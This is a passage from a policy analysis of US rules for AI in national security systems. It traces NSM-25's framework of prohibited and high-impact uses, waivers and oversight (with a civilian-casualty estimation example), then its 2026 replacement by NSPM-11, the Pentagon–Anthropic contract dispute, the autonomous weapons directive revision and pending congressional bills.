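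Defenders of the framework put more weight on flexibility. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, warned in Just Security that China would not respect American limits, and urged the government to keep reviewing the lists so that they did not rule out valuable uses. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, thought the balance was right. He told Breaking Defense, in *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024), that the rules made clear what was off limits and still allowed rapid adoption where agencies could test a system's safety. Sullivan promised regular updates to the framework.

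### Inventories and oversight officials

Every year, agencies had to list their high-impact uses, including those operating under waivers, and describe the purpose, benefits and risks of each. The list went to the national security adviser, but agencies did not have to publish it. The public would receive only the total number of waivers in each department or group of agencies, the number still active, and any unclassified categories that a department had added to the prohibited or high-impact lists. Readers could not tell from these totals whether an agency had waived a training requirement for a translation program or realistic testing for a watchlist.

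Each agency also needed a chief AI officer and an AI governance board of senior officials within 60 days. Other officials were to oversee privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety, and report directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy. Their annual reports had to include the scope and justification of all waivers and be as open as secrecy rules allowed.

Patel doubted that this would work. Existing reports of this kind had often contained little detail, and the oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling. Outsiders could not tell whether a program came under the framework or OMB's rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), a statement by a privacy group, also found no clear requirement for independent oversight.

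Critics wanted the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, to provide oversight, but neither NSM-25 nor the framework mentions it. Deeks pointed out that the documents also did not require agencies to report to Congress. The argument that clear rules speed adoption does not justify this omission, because a confidential yearly report to the intelligence and defense committees would have delayed few projects. Lawmakers could then have seen how often agencies set the rules aside.

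### An example: estimating civilian casualties

Suppose a US command is planning an air strike on a warehouse overseas. An AI tool analyzes drone footage and phone locations and estimates that three civilians will be inside at night. A targeting officer checks the estimate and passes it to the commander, who decides whether to strike. The tool supports a military mission, so it is part of a national security system. The framework's exception for weapons does not apply because the tool neither selects nor engages targets.

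The sixth prohibition forbids using AI before a strike to estimate casualties, or even to identify whether noncombatants are present, unless the command meets two conditions.

The command must test the tool rigorously, within its well-defined uses and throughout its life. If the developers had tested it only on daytime footage of isolated compounds, the command could not use it for a city warehouse at night. A major software update would require new tests. The framework sets no minimum accuracy, so the Pentagon decides what accuracy is sufficient.

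Trained staff who are responsible for such estimates must also oversee the tool with appropriate judgment and care. A targeting officer who is trained for the work and prepared to reject the tool's estimate would qualify, but a software engineer who confirms that the program is running properly would not.

If both conditions are met, the ban no longer applies, but the use may still be high-impact. Casualty estimation is not among the seven activities presumed to be high-impact. OMB's appendix includes applying kinetic force, but the framework adopts that item only for activities with a link to the United States or to immigration, which a strike on foreigners abroad would usually lack. The tool must therefore be judged under the general definition. The law of war requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, so the estimate will often be a principal basis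 for a decision that puts lives at risk. This makes the tool high-impact in most cases. A command that treated the estimate as a minor input could argue that the tool is not high-impact. If that were correct, the framework would encourage the command to follow the minimum practices but not require it to.

If the tool is high-impact, the Pentagon's chief AI officer could waive some of the requirements for up to a year at a time. But the officer could not waive the two conditions, because the bar on waivers that Liang notes covers every prohibited use, not only the nuclear one.

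| Requirement for the tool | Origin | Could a waiver remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous testing within defined uses and throughout its life | Prohibition | No |
| Oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates | Prohibition | No |
| Written assessment of benefits, risks and data | High-impact safeguards | Yes |
| Independent evaluation | High-impact safeguards | Yes |
| Check for differences in accuracy between demographic groups | High-impact safeguards | Yes |
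| Periodic human reviews | High-impact safeguards | Yes |
| Compliance with the law of war | Existing law | No |

The demographic check is probably the most serious loss. A tool trained mostly on footage from one region might misidentify noncombatants in another, a concern delegates raised at the Declaration's first plenary. Rigorous testing should reveal such an error, but only if the testers look for it.

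## 2025 and 2026: from the debate over repeal to a replacement

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required senior White House advisers to review all policies and directives adopted under the revoked order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new goal of American "dominance" in AI. The new order did not name NSM-25, but the review could cover it because Executive Order 14110 had called for it.

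### The arguments over repeal

Trump had several ways to roll back or change NSM-25. According to *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), a January 2025 forecast from the Institute for Law & AI, he could issue a new memorandum or executive order rescinding all or part of it, normally after a National Security Council review. He could also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it. The narrowest option was for the council's deputies committee to amend only the framework.

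The case for repeal came mostly from Republican objections to Executive Order 14110. The party's 2024 platform said that the order hindered innovation, imposed left-wing ideas on AI and restricted speech. Some conservatives also suspected that large technology companies would use safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. These objections applied less to NSM-25 because, unlike the 2023 order, it placed no obligations on private companies. But Shaw saw a practical reason for full repeal. NSM-25 gave agencies more than 80 assignments, and a new White House might find it easier to cancel them all and reissue the ones it liked.

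Shaw expected the White House to begin any partial revision by cutting the provisions on bias and discrimination, which NSM-25 treated as one of nine main categories of AI risk. Shaw thought it could do so without affecting the rest of the memorandum.

The case for keeping most of NSM-25 was that it resembled Trump's earlier policy. In 2019 and 2020 Trump had signed orders that presented trustworthy AI as a way to speed up adoption, and the Biden White House made the same argument for NSM-25. Both parties also supported its efforts to protect American AI from China and to build more energy and computing capacity.

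The Declaration played little part in this debate. Shaw grouped the provisions into five themes, none of which was norms for military AI. The order to follow the Declaration therefore depended on whether the White House kept the documents containing that order.

### New civilian rules and old deadlines

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, as Executive Order 14179 had instructed. The new memorandum merged the categories of safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI". It kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a way for people to appeal, but dropped M-24-10's separate duties on algorithmic discrimination. Like its predecessor, it did not apply to national security systems.

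The change mattered to those systems anyway, because the broadest item on the framework's high-impact list referred to an appendix of M-24-10. Shaw had predicted that repealing M-24-10 would effectively stop the framework from using that appendix. If Shaw was right, a domestic intelligence program that monitored social media was no longer presumed to be high-impact after April 2025. The agency would have had to apply the minimum safeguards only if the program met the framework's general definition or another item on the list.

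NSM-25's deadlines for the State Department's strategy and the departments' own guidance fell in February and April 2025. Officials had to decide how much effort to put into work that the White House was reviewing and might cancel. The president could also have stopped the work informally, so the fact that NSM-25 remained formally in effect is weak evidence that agencies were carrying it out. Neither NSPM-11 nor its accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), reports which assignments agencies had completed.

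At least one assignment from NSM-25 continued in altered form. The memorandum had made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it in that role.

US diplomacy on AI moved further from Biden's approach. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made international diplomacy one of its three pillars, but said that too many international bodies had backed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. NSM-25 had called for US diplomacy to be consistent with the G7's code of conduct.

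### Contracts and a summit in early 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such a contract, a company cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected these terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company was willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon but refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but said that the leading models at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon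 was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was mainly about who would decide on future uses.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

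Anthropic's limits were stricter than the framework, which was still formally in force but did not completely ban either use. Both uses could have been lawful in some form, and under Hegseth's policy only the government's own rules would have restricted them.

The United States also stepped back from the REAIM process that February. At the third summit, in Spain, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. The United States had supported the document from the previous summit, in Seoul. Declining to sign in Spain did not withdraw the US endorsement of the US-led Political Declaration, which is separate from REAIM, but it made the United States a less convincing advocate for common rules.

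### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump organized NSPM-11 around four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build or customize their own where commercial products do not fit.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. No company may be able to disable or materially change a system that a mission depends on without the government's approval.
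- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for the lawful use of AI. Agencies may not use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, which the Biden White House issued to carry out part of NSM-25. It is less clear whether it also includes guidance that individual departments wrote. Section 3(e) directs agencies to update their existing policies after the new guidance arrives, which suggests that some of those policies were to stay in place until then.

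| Subject | NSM-25 and the framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| The Declaration | Military use of AI "shall adhere" to it | No mention |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, in a published list | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A published list with twelve minimum practices | No list; a separate policy is to govern AI in national security systems |
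| Testing | Compulsory for high-impact uses | Required for AI across the national security agencies |
| Nuclear decisions | A human must stay "in the loop" | No mention |
| Allies | A strategy to promote shared norms | A strategy to address threats from foreign AI |

NSPM-11 is broader than the framework on testing. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had until October 3, 2026, to propose standard methods for testing AI. But NSPM-11 does not specify when a failed test should stop a system from entering service. The memorandum mentions human oversight of AI only in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

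The rescission took effect immediately, but several replacement policies, including a classified annex, were due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. In the meantime, commands no longer had to meet the framework's two conditions for using AI to estimate civilian casualties. The law of war and NSPM-11's general testing requirement still applied.

Section 3(c) assigned another policy, with the same deadline, to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. The policy must govern the use of AI in national security systems, include reporting requirements and be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Consistency with M-25-21 could bring back impact assessments and a high-impact category, and could even give members of the public a route of appeal, which the framework lacked. But the qualification lets the drafters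 leave any of this out, and NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy.

NSPM-11 is most specific about contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. These exceptions let agencies keep a supplier that the policy would otherwise exclude, unlike the framework's waivers, which had let agencies skip a safeguard.

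### Assessments of the replacement

The White House described NSM-25 as outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The first charge presumably refers to the provisions on bias and discrimination, but the White House could have removed those without repealing the rest. The White House fact sheet does not identify any passage that encouraged reliance on one vendor. It also mentions that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. NSM-25 was still formally in force at the time, so it had not prevented a large expansion involving several suppliers.

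*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of assessments from the Council on Foreign Relations by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, was more favorable than most critics were. Horowitz, who had welcomed Biden's framework in 2024, found "more continuity than change". Both memorandums hold commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, which Horowitz considers the right basis for governing it. But he argued that accountability works only if the people running the system respect checks and balances, and his main doubt was whether this White House did.

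Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that NSPM-11 was more than deregulation. In his account, the government depends on AI it did not build and is using contracts and its own testing to make it trustworthy. He contrasted this with Biden's approach, which relied on voluntary testing through a civilian agency and pressed for shared international norms. Nguyen also thought the Anthropic dispute had left open whether companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are acceptable. He wanted Congress to put the main safeguards into law.

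The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was also positive. In a statement by Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it welcomed the updates to military policy and the plans to recruit technical staff.

The privacy group EPIC disagreed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it mainly objected that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but gives them little information on how to do so. EPIC also criticized a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot take those protections away, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow applicable law. But an agency might still design its internal checks around citizens alone.

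Horowitz is right about the broad principles, and EPIC is right about the detailed rules. In 2025, an official could look up whether AI was allowed to make the final decision on an asylum claim. NSPM-11 doesn't cover that question, so the official would have to look in another policy or in the law.

### The rewrite of the weapons directive

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Horowitz said people had already expected an update and it made sense given the pace of technical change. He suggested that a clearer text would help, because the public now closely follows a document written for Pentagon staff.

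The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Outsiders have little basis for judging how well the existing process works because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

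Outside experts concentrated on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing terms instead of replacing them. The CSIS study proposed the larger change of treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive could then cover many more programs, including software that only suggests targets, and the Pentagon might respond by making the reviews lighter.

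No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version would remain in effect until the Pentagon replaced it. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change, even one it does not make public.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to expand its use of drones. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1. Many drones are not autonomous weapons under the directive, since a human operator selects their targets. But a command meant to field drones in large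 numbers will probably have reasons to automate more of the target selection.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could make rules that a later president cannot revoke alone. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reported that the section largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority agreed to include it.

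The draft would write the directive's senior reviews into law and explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. Systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. Several of these requirements are stricter versions of the Declaration's measures. For instance, the Senate text would make the ability to deactivate a system mandatory.

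One weakness is the enforcement plan. The committee gave an important testing role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 had only stated, as policy, that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The proposed ban would be stronger than that statement. It would be narrower than the framework's ban because it would not clearly cover the information that reaches a president. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

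The House committee's version, approved on June 5, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the subjects in the Senate bill. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text, and the Arms Control Association considered the Senate provisions' prospects uncertain. The bill was probably still open on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both committees.

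### The Declaration after NSPM-11

NSPM-11 does not withdraw the United States from the Declaration, and the US endorsement can continue without a domestic order supporting it. But in June 2026 the United States lost the White House instruction that made the Declaration's commitments binding on its own agencies.

NSPM-11 still overlaps in part with the Political Declaration. It requires lawful use, as measure B does, and testing, as measure I does. It orders training in the limits of AI systems, which is part of measure G. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to measure J.

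The clearest gap in NSPM-11 is on unintended bias (measure D). The memorandum mentions only "ideological bias", which would not naturally cover a targeting tool that misidentifies civilians in one region more often than in another. It also omits automation bias and methods that defense personnel can audit.

The larger change is in diplomacy. NSM-25 included an instruction to promote the Declaration's measures. In NSPM-11, the White House instead tells intelligence agencies to study foreign AI technologies and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten US security or competitiveness, and then tells the State Department to work with allies to address those threats. Diplomats can still promote the Declaration, but NSPM-11 does not instruct them to.
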